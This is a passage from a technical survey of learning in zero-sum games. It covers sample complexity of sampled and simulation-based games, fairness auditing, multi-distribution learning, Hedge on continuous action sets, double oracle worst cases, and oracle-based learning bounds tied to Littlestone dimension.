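It is enough to check single actions, since the error for a pair of mixtures is a weighted average of the errors for pairs of actions. Rakhlin and colleagues show a similar result for the sequential setting, where adding all mixtures to a class leaves its sequential Rademacher complexity unchanged. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (Anderson and Benedikt, 2025) studies the related problem of inferring an unknown mixture from examples of its average payoffs. It bounds the number of examples in terms of the dimensions of the underlying class when the data may be noisy, and gives counterexamples for data that fit some mixture exactly.

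The estimates have to be uniformly accurate because the players choose their strategies after seeing the data. If one player can choose any function as a classifier, a function that memorises the sample makes no mistakes in the sampled game but may do no better than guessing on new data.

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019) apply this reasoning to games whose payoffs come from a simulator, in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*. In the running example, an exact equilibrium of the sampled game has a true gap of at most 0.01 if every entry is within 0.005. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the million entries, this takes

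$$\frac{2\ln(2\times 10^6/0.05)}{0.005^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ million}$$

runs per entry for 95% confidence, or 1.4 trillion runs in total if each run covers one entry. Most simulators are less noisy than this worst case. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Properties in Simulation-Based Games*, use bounds that depend on the variance and stop sampling entries that are already accurate enough. If each payoff had a known standard deviation of 0.1, Bernstein's inequality would reduce the number to about 19,000 runs per entry.

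### Infinite classes on a fixed sample

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses a game of this kind to train fair classifiers. A classifier can treat men and women alike, and young and old alike, while treating older women badly. A learner mixes classifiers from one class, and an auditor searches a class of groups for one that the mixture treats unfairly. The paper weights the unfairness by the size of the group, because a sample may contain nobody from a very small group.

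The payoffs depend on how often a classifier says yes to a member of a group, so these frequencies must be accurate for every pair of classifier and group. If the classifiers have VC dimension $d_1$ and the groups $d_2$, the number of patterns on a sample is at most the product of two Sauer–Shelah bounds. The exponents add, and the required sample is of order

$$\frac{d_1+d_2+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

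up to a logarithmic factor. For example, linear classifiers on nine attributes have dimension 10, and groups defined by a linear rule on four attributes have dimension 5. With the constants in the proof above, about 640,000 people are enough to get every frequency within 0.05 with 95% confidence. As in the hiding game, a much smaller sample may be enough in practice.

On a fixed sample, only finitely many classifiers and groups give different results. The logarithm of their number is about $d_1\log n$ for the learner's classifiers and $d_2\log n$ for the auditor's groups, where n is the sample size, so the regret bounds for finite games apply and don't depend on the Littlestone dimension. Kearns and colleagues prove convergence for a no-regret learner against a best-responding auditor, and use fictitious play in their experiments.

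Threshold functions are not a problem here either, because the data come from one fixed distribution and neither player can choose the next data point in response to the other. The true game also has a value, since for every α > 0 some finite game has payoffs within α of the true game's payoffs.

### Fresh samples in every round

Players can also draw new data in each round. Suppose both use the sampled version of Hedge in the running example, but simulate the row or column of payoffs instead of reading it from the table. The mixtures depend on earlier simulations, but the errors in new simulations don't, so each action's errors still average out. The errors now have to average out only for the 2,000 individual actions, rather than for the million pairs. Adding them to Hedge's regret gives a gap of at most 0.01, with 95% confidence, after about 6.7 million rounds. At 2,000 simulations a round,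 that is about 13 billion simulations, compared with 1.4 trillion for the whole table.

*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) applies this idea to multi-distribution learning. A learner wants one prediction rule that works well for each of k populations, such as the patients of k hospitals, and an opponent chooses the population on which the rule does worst. Uniform accuracy of ε over N rules requires on the order of (log N + log k)/ε² patients from each hospital, or k times that in total.

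With fresh samples, the learner needs only one patient per round, from a hospital drawn from the opponent's current mixture, and can check every rule on that patient. This takes about log N/ε² patients. The opponent uses a bandit algorithm, which also needs one patient per round and takes about k log k/ε². The total is of order

$$\frac{\log N + k\log k}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

With 100 hospitals, log N = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 580,000 patients, compared with 40 million for the uniform bound, ignoring constants in both.

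Infinite classes of rules were harder because the learner can't take a union bound over the rules. The theorem for independent samples doesn't apply directly either, because the mixture of hospitals depends on past samples. Haghtalab and colleagues first used data from every hospital to reduce the class to a finite one, which could require on the order of dk/ε extra samples for VC dimension d.

Peng's *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning* and *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, both from 2023, removed the need for these extra samples. The second paper's algorithm needs (d + k)/ε² samples up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order. It reuses old samples, and the number it keeps from each hospital is proportional to the largest weight the opponent has given that hospital so far. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that these largest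 weights add up to only a polylogarithmic amount, so the total number of samples stays small.

### Which guarantee needs which version

In this table, d is the dimension named in the same row, and the sample sizes and regret bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Guarantee | Uniform convergence needed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Low regret for both players gives a small gap | None | Exact identity |
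| Low regret with n actions and known payoffs | None beyond the ln n in Hedge's bound | Regret √(T log n) |
| A win-lose game and all its subgames have values | None | No copy of the larger number game |
| A few actions can replace any mixture | Independent samples, over the opponent's actions | d/ε² actions, with d the VC dimension |
| Low regret over infinitely many actions against any opponent, with win-lose payoffs | Sequential, over the player's own actions | Regret √(dT), with d the Littlestone dimension |
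| An equilibrium of a sampled game is nearly one of the true game | Independent samples, over all pairs of actions | (d₁ + d₂)/ε² samples, with d₁ and d₂ the VC dimensions in the fairness game |
| Self-play with fresh samples, n actions each | None over pairs, only a union bound over single actions | log n/ε² rounds |
| One rule for k populations, from an infinite class | Independent samples, with a stock for each population | (d + k)/ε² samples, with d the VC dimension |

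## How many iterations do infinite games take?

Hedge needs at most 8 ln n/ε² rounds in a finite game with n actions a side. With infinitely many actions, some other measure of the game has to take the place of ln n. The choice of measure also affects how much work goes into each iteration:

| What the game must satisfy | Method | Iterations for a gap of ε | What one iteration needs |
|---|---|---|---|
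| Payoffs change gradually over a d-dimensional cube | Hedge on a grid | d log(1/ε)/ε² | Payoffs at about (1/ε)^d points |
| Wins and losses only, Littlestone dimension d | No-regret learning over all actions | d/ε² | Littlestone dimensions of many subclasses |
| Continuous payoffs on compact sets | Double oracle | Finite, with no general rate | Two best responses and the solution of a finite game |
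| Wins and losses only, Littlestone dimension d | Alternating best responses | Exponential in d/ε² | About 1/ε² best responses |

These counts ignore constants, and the second and fourth rows also ignore logarithms.

### Payoffs that change gradually

Suppose each player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1, such as d prices. If a player changes each number by at most r, the payoff changes by at most Lr, for some constant L. We can cut the range of each number into intervals of length h and let the players use only the grid of midpoints. Every choice is within h/2 of a grid point in each coordinate, so a player gains at most Lh/2 from being able to choose points off the grid. With two players, the gap in the full game is therefore at most Lh larger than the gap on the grid.

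With h = ε/(2L), the grid adds at most ε/2 to the gap, and Hedge has to bring the gap on the grid down to ε/2. Each player has $(2L/\varepsilon)^d$ grid points, so Hedge's bound becomes

$$T = \frac{8\,\ln\big((2L/\varepsilon)^d\big)}{(\varepsilon/2)^2} = \frac{32\,d\,\ln(2L/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

| d | Grid points per player | Rounds with Hedge | Rounds with optimistic Hedge |
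|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.7 million | 4,439 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 3.4 million | 8,678 |
| 10 | 10²³ | 17 million | 42,587 |

Going from one dimension to ten multiplies the number of rounds by ten, but no computer could update 10²³ weights in each of them.

If a method can only look up payoffs one pair of actions at a time, the number of lookups it needs still grows exponentially with the dimension d. Suppose the column player has a single action, and the row player earns 0 everywhere except near an unknown point, where the payoff rises to 2ε. This bump fits inside a cube with sides 4ε/L, so there are about $(L/4\varepsilon)^d$ separate places it could be. A method that hasn't checked all of them may miss the bump and be left with a gap of 2ε. In ten dimensions, with the same L and ε, there are about 95 trillion places to check. Payoffs that are concave in the row player's action and convex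 in the column player's have no hidden bumps, which is why mirror-prox can reach its 1/T rate on them without a grid.

### Hedge without a grid

Hedge can also run directly on the continuum. The row player draws a point $s$ from a density proportional to $\exp(\eta\,G(s))$, where $G(s)$ is what $s$ would have earned so far. In *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Nash Equilibria*, Balandat, Krichene and colleagues derive this rule from dual averaging, a general method that also allows penalties other than Hedge's entropy term.

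Hedge's regret proof compares the total weight with the weight of the best single action, but under a density a single point has weight zero. We can use a small cube around the best point instead. If the cube has sides of length r, its volume is $r^d$, and over T rounds every point in it earns at most LrT less than the best one. The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives

$$R \;\le\; \frac{d\,\ln(1/r)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2} + L\,r\,T .$$

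The small cube appears only in the proof, so we can choose its size afterwards. With r = 1/√T and a suitable learning rate, regret is of order √(dT ln T), and the gap of the players' average strategies falls like √(d ln T/T).

Balandat and colleagues' theorem covers sets of other shapes, as long as they have no isolated points or vanishingly thin parts. The learning rate falls over time, so the players don't have to know T in advance. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T against arbitrary payoff functions, so their regret bound is within a factor of √(log T) of the best possible. The algorithm can still take a lot of computation, because a player has to know the density's integral over the whole set to draw from it. When the payoffs have many peaks, computing that integral can take as much work as using a grid.

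A second theorem concerns the strategies themselves. If both players' average regret goes to zero, the distributions of the actions they have drawn approach the set of equilibria with probability 1. This result has no rate. In one of the examples, both players choose a number between 0 and 1, and the row player receives

$$s_1 s_2 - 0.418\,s_1 - 0.582\,s_2 .$$

Over 500,000 rounds of Hedge, the distribution of the row player's past choices approached a density proportional to $e^{s}$, and the column player's approached one proportional to $e^{-s}$. The densities from which the players drew their choices kept oscillating around these two. The game has many other equilibria, because any pair of row and column strategies with averages of 0.582 and 0.418, respectively, is an equilibrium. For example, the players could always choose those two numbers.

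### Fictitious play on continuous games

In 1954 Danskin extended Robinson's convergence theorem to continuous payoffs on compact sets, but gave no rate. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, studied fictitious play in continuous time, for payoffs that are concave in one player's strategy and convex in the other's. There the gap falls like 1/t, as it does in finite games. They also proved that ordinary fictitious play, in discrete time, converges, but their proof gives no rate.

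No rate of the form $t^{-c}$ can hold for all continuous games, because the slow finite games from November 2026 can be extended to continuous ones. Each player's actions become equally spaced points between 0 and 1, and linear interpolation gives the payoffs between them. If the opponent has played only these points, a player's total payoff is piecewise linear with breaks only at them, so it is highest at one of these points. When the best response in the finite game is unique, it is also the unique best response in the continuous game. Both games then have the same history, and the gap falls like $t^{-1/k}$ in both.

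### The price of a small number of rounds

Grids and densities don't help when the actions have no natural distance between them. In a win-loss game with a finite Littlestone dimension, no-regret learning can still approximate the value, even if both players have infinitely many actions. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a no-regret learner that reaches a gap of ε in about d/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the larger of the two players' Littlestone dimensions.

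But each round relies on Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm. To predict an unknown row's entry in some column, this algorithm divides the rows that are still possible into those with a 0 there and those with a 1, then predicts the entry whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. A mistake leaves only the other group, whose dimension is smaller than that of the rows before the split, so the algorithm makes at most d mistakes.

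*Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2023) reviews how hard these dimensions are to compute. For a finite table with n entries, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no algorithm can compute the Littlestone dimension in time $n^{o(\log n)}$, which rules out polynomial time. Hasrati and Ben-David found infinite classes of finite dimension, each given as a list of programs, for which no computer program can carry out the standard optimal algorithm.

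### Double oracle

A best response is often easier to find than a Littlestone dimension, since it only requires solving a one-player problem. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003. It keeps a list of actions for each player, starting with one each, and repeats these steps:

1. Find an exact equilibrium of the small game in which both players may use only their listed actions.
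2. Find each player's best response, among all actions, to the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium.
3. Stop if these best responses show that the gap in the full game is at most ε. Otherwise, add them to the lists.

If neither best response is new, neither player can gain by leaving their list, and the gap is zero. Every iteration except the last therefore adds at least one action, so an m-by-n game takes at most m + n − 1 iterations.

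The algorithm usually stops much sooner. Zhang and Sandholm report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) that tens or hundreds of iterations tend to produce strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. For such games, researchers train the best responses with deep reinforcement learning, and have used versions of this approach for StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a shorter form of Stratego.

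The worst case is much less favourable. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's games, each player names a whole number from 0 to $2^k-1$. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the largest number. Suppose both lists start with 0. The unique best response to 0 is 1, and the equilibrium of the small game on {0, 1} is then for both to name 1, to which the unique best response is 2. The algorithm climbs through all $2^k$ numbers in this way. The gap stays at the largest possible value until the final iteration, when it drops to zero. (Fictitious play climbs one number per round from the same start.)

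This game has a short description. The players can announce the binary digits of their numbers one at a time, without seeing each other's. The game's states then only have to record who is ahead and whether the final lead could still be exactly one, so the number of states is proportional to k. With k = 20, this small game takes more than a million iterations. Choosing the starting numbers at random doesn't help much, because the expected number of iterations is still of order $2^k$.

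Hidden digits aren't essential. In another game, chance picks one of k positions, both players see it, and each plays 0 or 1. At position 1, the row player wins if their choices match. At every other position, the column player wins only if they play 1 and the row player plays 0. The row player should therefore play 1 at those positions and mix 0 and 1 at position 1.

A plan for this game is a string of k digits, read as a binary number with position 1 as the leading digit. The row player starts at 11…1 and the column player at 00…0. Against 11…1, only position 1 matters, so all $2^{k-1}$ column plans that begin with 0 are equally good. Suppose that the algorithm adds these plans in increasing order and that the row player's best response is always to copy the column player's current plan.

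To win at every position against the column player's newest plan, the row player would need a plan with a 0 at position 1 and a 1 wherever the newest plan has a 1. Read as a number, such a plan is at least as large as the newest plan, but every plan on the row player's list except 11…1 is smaller. So 11…1 against the newest plan is an equilibrium of the small game, and the gap is still 2/k. This can go on for at least $2^{k-1}$ iterations, although the game has only k positions where a player makes a decision.

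This happens only with very unlucky choices among ties. The column player gains nothing from the plans it adds, so a rule that adds only responses with some minimum gain would stop the process, though it wouldn't help in the number game. Other variants build the small game out of single moves or sequences of moves, so that a few best responses make many combined plans available. In games like this one, where the possible histories form a tree, the number of iterations these variants need is only polynomial in the size of the game.

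### Double oracle on a continuum

The same algorithm works when each player's actions form a compact set and the payoffs are continuous. Kroupa and Votroubek (2021), in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, prove that it stops after finitely many iterations for every ε > 0, extending an earlier result for two-player zero-sum games to any number of players. If it never stopped, infinitely many of the added actions would cluster around some point. By continuity, the later ones would earn almost the same as nearby actions already on the list. The small game's equilibrium does at least as well as any action on the list, so the gain from new actions would shrink to zero and the gap would fall below ε.

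The theorem gives no rate, but we can get one if payoffs change by at most Lr when a player's coordinates each change by at most r. When the gap is above ε, at least one player gains more than ε/2 from their new action. That action must be further than ε/(2L) from every action on the player's list, because a closer one would gain at most ε/2. The unit cube in d dimensions can hold at most about $(2L/\varepsilon)^d$ points that far apart, so the algorithm stops within about twice that many iterations. For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 400 iterations in one dimension and 2 × 10²³ in ten.

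Double oracle can take exponentially many iterations. Suppose each player in the number game chooses the probability of a 1 for each of the k digits, instead of the digits themselves. A choice is now a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the expected payoff is a polynomial. If we scale the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, L is at most 2k. The unique best response to a definite number is still the next number up, because leaving any digit uncertain would put some probability on worse replies. Starting from zero, double oracle therefore visits all $2^k$ corners of the cube.

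### Alternating best responses

Assos and colleagues give a variant that comes with a bound for games without any continuity. It grows out of the proof that a game with no value must contain a triangle, in which the players take turns adding mixtures. Payoffs are between 0 and 1, and each player again starts with one listed action. An iteration has two halves:

1. The row player may use any row, but the column player only listed columns. Hedge picks among the listed columns, and the oracle supplies the row player's best responses. For a list of n columns, this reaches a gap of ε after about log n/ε² rounds. The algorithm adds the rows it used to the row player's list.
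2. The players swap roles. Hedge picks among the listed rows, the oracle supplies columns, and the algorithm adds these to the column player's list.

After each half, the algorithm computes the value of the finite game on the current lists. The first half can only raise this value and the second can only lower it. If either half changes the value by at most ε, the algorithm stops and returns the column player's strategy from the first half and the row player's from the second. Both strategies were trained against an opponent who could use every action.

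To see why these strategies are good enough, let $v$ be the listed game's value after the first half, and suppose the second half lowers it by at most $\varepsilon$. The column player's strategy concedes at most $v+2\varepsilon$ to any row, where one $\varepsilon$ comes from Hedge and the other from listing only the rows that came up. By the same reasoning, the row player's strategy secures at least the final value minus $2\varepsilon$, which is at least $v-3\varepsilon$. The gap is therefore at most $5\varepsilon$. The other stopping case is similar.

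Suppose the algorithm runs for T iterations. In nearly every iteration, the value rises by more than ε and then falls by more than ε, while staying between 0 and 1. If we divide [0, 1] into intervals of length ε/2, some interval contains the value at the end of at least εT/2 iterations. Call its upper end θ. In each of those iterations, the value is at least θ + ε/2 before the column player responds and at most θ afterwards.

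Because the lists only grow, the row player's best mixture from one of these iterations has a payoff of at least θ + ε/2 against every column listed in an earlier one. The column player's best mixture keeps the payoff of every row listed up to that iteration at or below θ. The player with the later mixture therefore does better, as in the larger number game, and the mixtures form a triangle of size at least εT/2 with a margin of ε/2. If the game has no long triangle of mixtures, the algorithm must stop.

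A finite Littlestone dimension d limits the length of such triangles. A triangle with $2^k$ mixtures on each side lets us run a binary search of depth k. As with threshold functions, this keeps the sequential Rademacher complexity high, here at least of order ε because of the triangle's margin. But that complexity is at most of order √(d/k), and mixing actions doesn't increase it. So k is at most of order d/ε², and the triangle's size is at most

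$$2^{\,C d/\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant C. The number of iterations and the total number of best responses have bounds of the same form.

Assos and colleagues also prove a bound that is exponential in the threshold dimension, with the VC dimension and 1/ε also in the exponent. This bound can be much smaller than the first, because the threshold dimension is sometimes only about the logarithm of the Littlestone dimension. Both bounds extend to payoffs between 0 and 1 if the dimensions are replaced by their fat versions.

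### Can a better method avoid the exponential?

An algorithm that learns about actions only through a best-response oracle, as this one does, can need a number of calls exponential in the Littlestone dimension d. Take the larger number game with the numbers 1 to $2^d$, where ties go to the row player. Its Littlestone dimension is d. Suppose each player starts with the number 1 and the oracle always returns the smallest best response. The best response to a mixture of rows is one more than the largest number in the mixture, and the best response to a mixture of columns is the largest number in it. Each call therefore raises the largest known number by at most one. The row player can't guarantee any chance of winning until it can name $2^d$, so the gap stays at 1 for at least $2^d-1$ calls. Randomising the queries makes no difference. The 1/ε² in the exponent of the algorithm's bound might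 still be improved.

If the method had a list of every action, two calls would be enough. The best column against a uniform mixture of all rows is $2^d$, and the best row against that column is also $2^d$, a row that always wins. But some games are hard even with a list. Hazan and Koren's lower bound of roughly √N calls applies to methods that can name all N actions. The Littlestone dimension of such a game is at most log₂ N, so their bound is also exponential in the dimension.

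Since 2023, researchers have mostly studied the corresponding prediction problem, in which a learner predicts the entries of an unknown row. Kozachinskiy and Steifer consider learners that receive, after each answer, some function that fits all the answers so far. Their learner predicts by majority vote among functions it received after earlier mistakes, and makes at most on the order of $256^d$ mistakes.

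A simple adversary forces at least $2^{d+1}-1$ iterations by contradicting every prediction and supplying any function that fits its answers. After that many iterations it has shown at most $2^{d+1}-1$ functions, and a class that small has Littlestone dimension at most $d$. A more careful adversary raises the lower bound to $3^d$.

In *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) give the learner a stronger oracle, which finds the best-fitting function for any labelled data the learner submits. Any learner that calls the oracle finitely many times still makes on the order of $2^d$ mistakes, even if it randomises. The adversary draws its questions from a sequence of nested boxes whose positions depend on random real numbers. With probability one, none of the learner's queries lands in a future box, so the learner gets no information about the next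 answer from the oracle.

When no function fits the data perfectly, regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T\,2^d}$. Average regret then takes about $2^d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach $\varepsilon$, while $d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough for a learner who knows the class. For $d = 20$, that is about 50,000 times as many. This bound applies to a single learner facing an adversary, so it doesn't directly limit how fast two cooperating players can find an equilibrium.

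Knowing the questions in advance removes the exponential. Attias and colleagues show that the learner can then reconstruct every possible pattern of answers to T questions with about $T^{V+1}$ calls, where V is the VC dimension, and use these patterns to predict as well as if it had known the class. Each call only has to report whether some function in the class fits the submitted data.

Learning thresholds on an unknown order takes far fewer oracle calls if the oracle also returns a function that fits. The learner picks two questions at random from those still in doubt and asks for a function that answers them differently. With constant probability, the function gives each answer to at least a third of the questions in doubt. If the learner predicts with such a function, each mistake removes a constant fraction of those questions, so the learner makes O(log T) calls and O(log T) mistakes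 on average.

The number of mistakes and oracle calls a deterministic learner makes depends on which function the oracle returns. Li (2026) proves in *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* that if the oracle always returns the smallest threshold that fits, mistakes and calls over T questions total at least T − 1 in the worst case. A learner that makes at most 100 mistakes on a million questions then needs about 999,900 calls. If the oracle instead returns the middle threshold among those that fit, the learner can answer the same questions with at most 20 calls and 20 mistakes.
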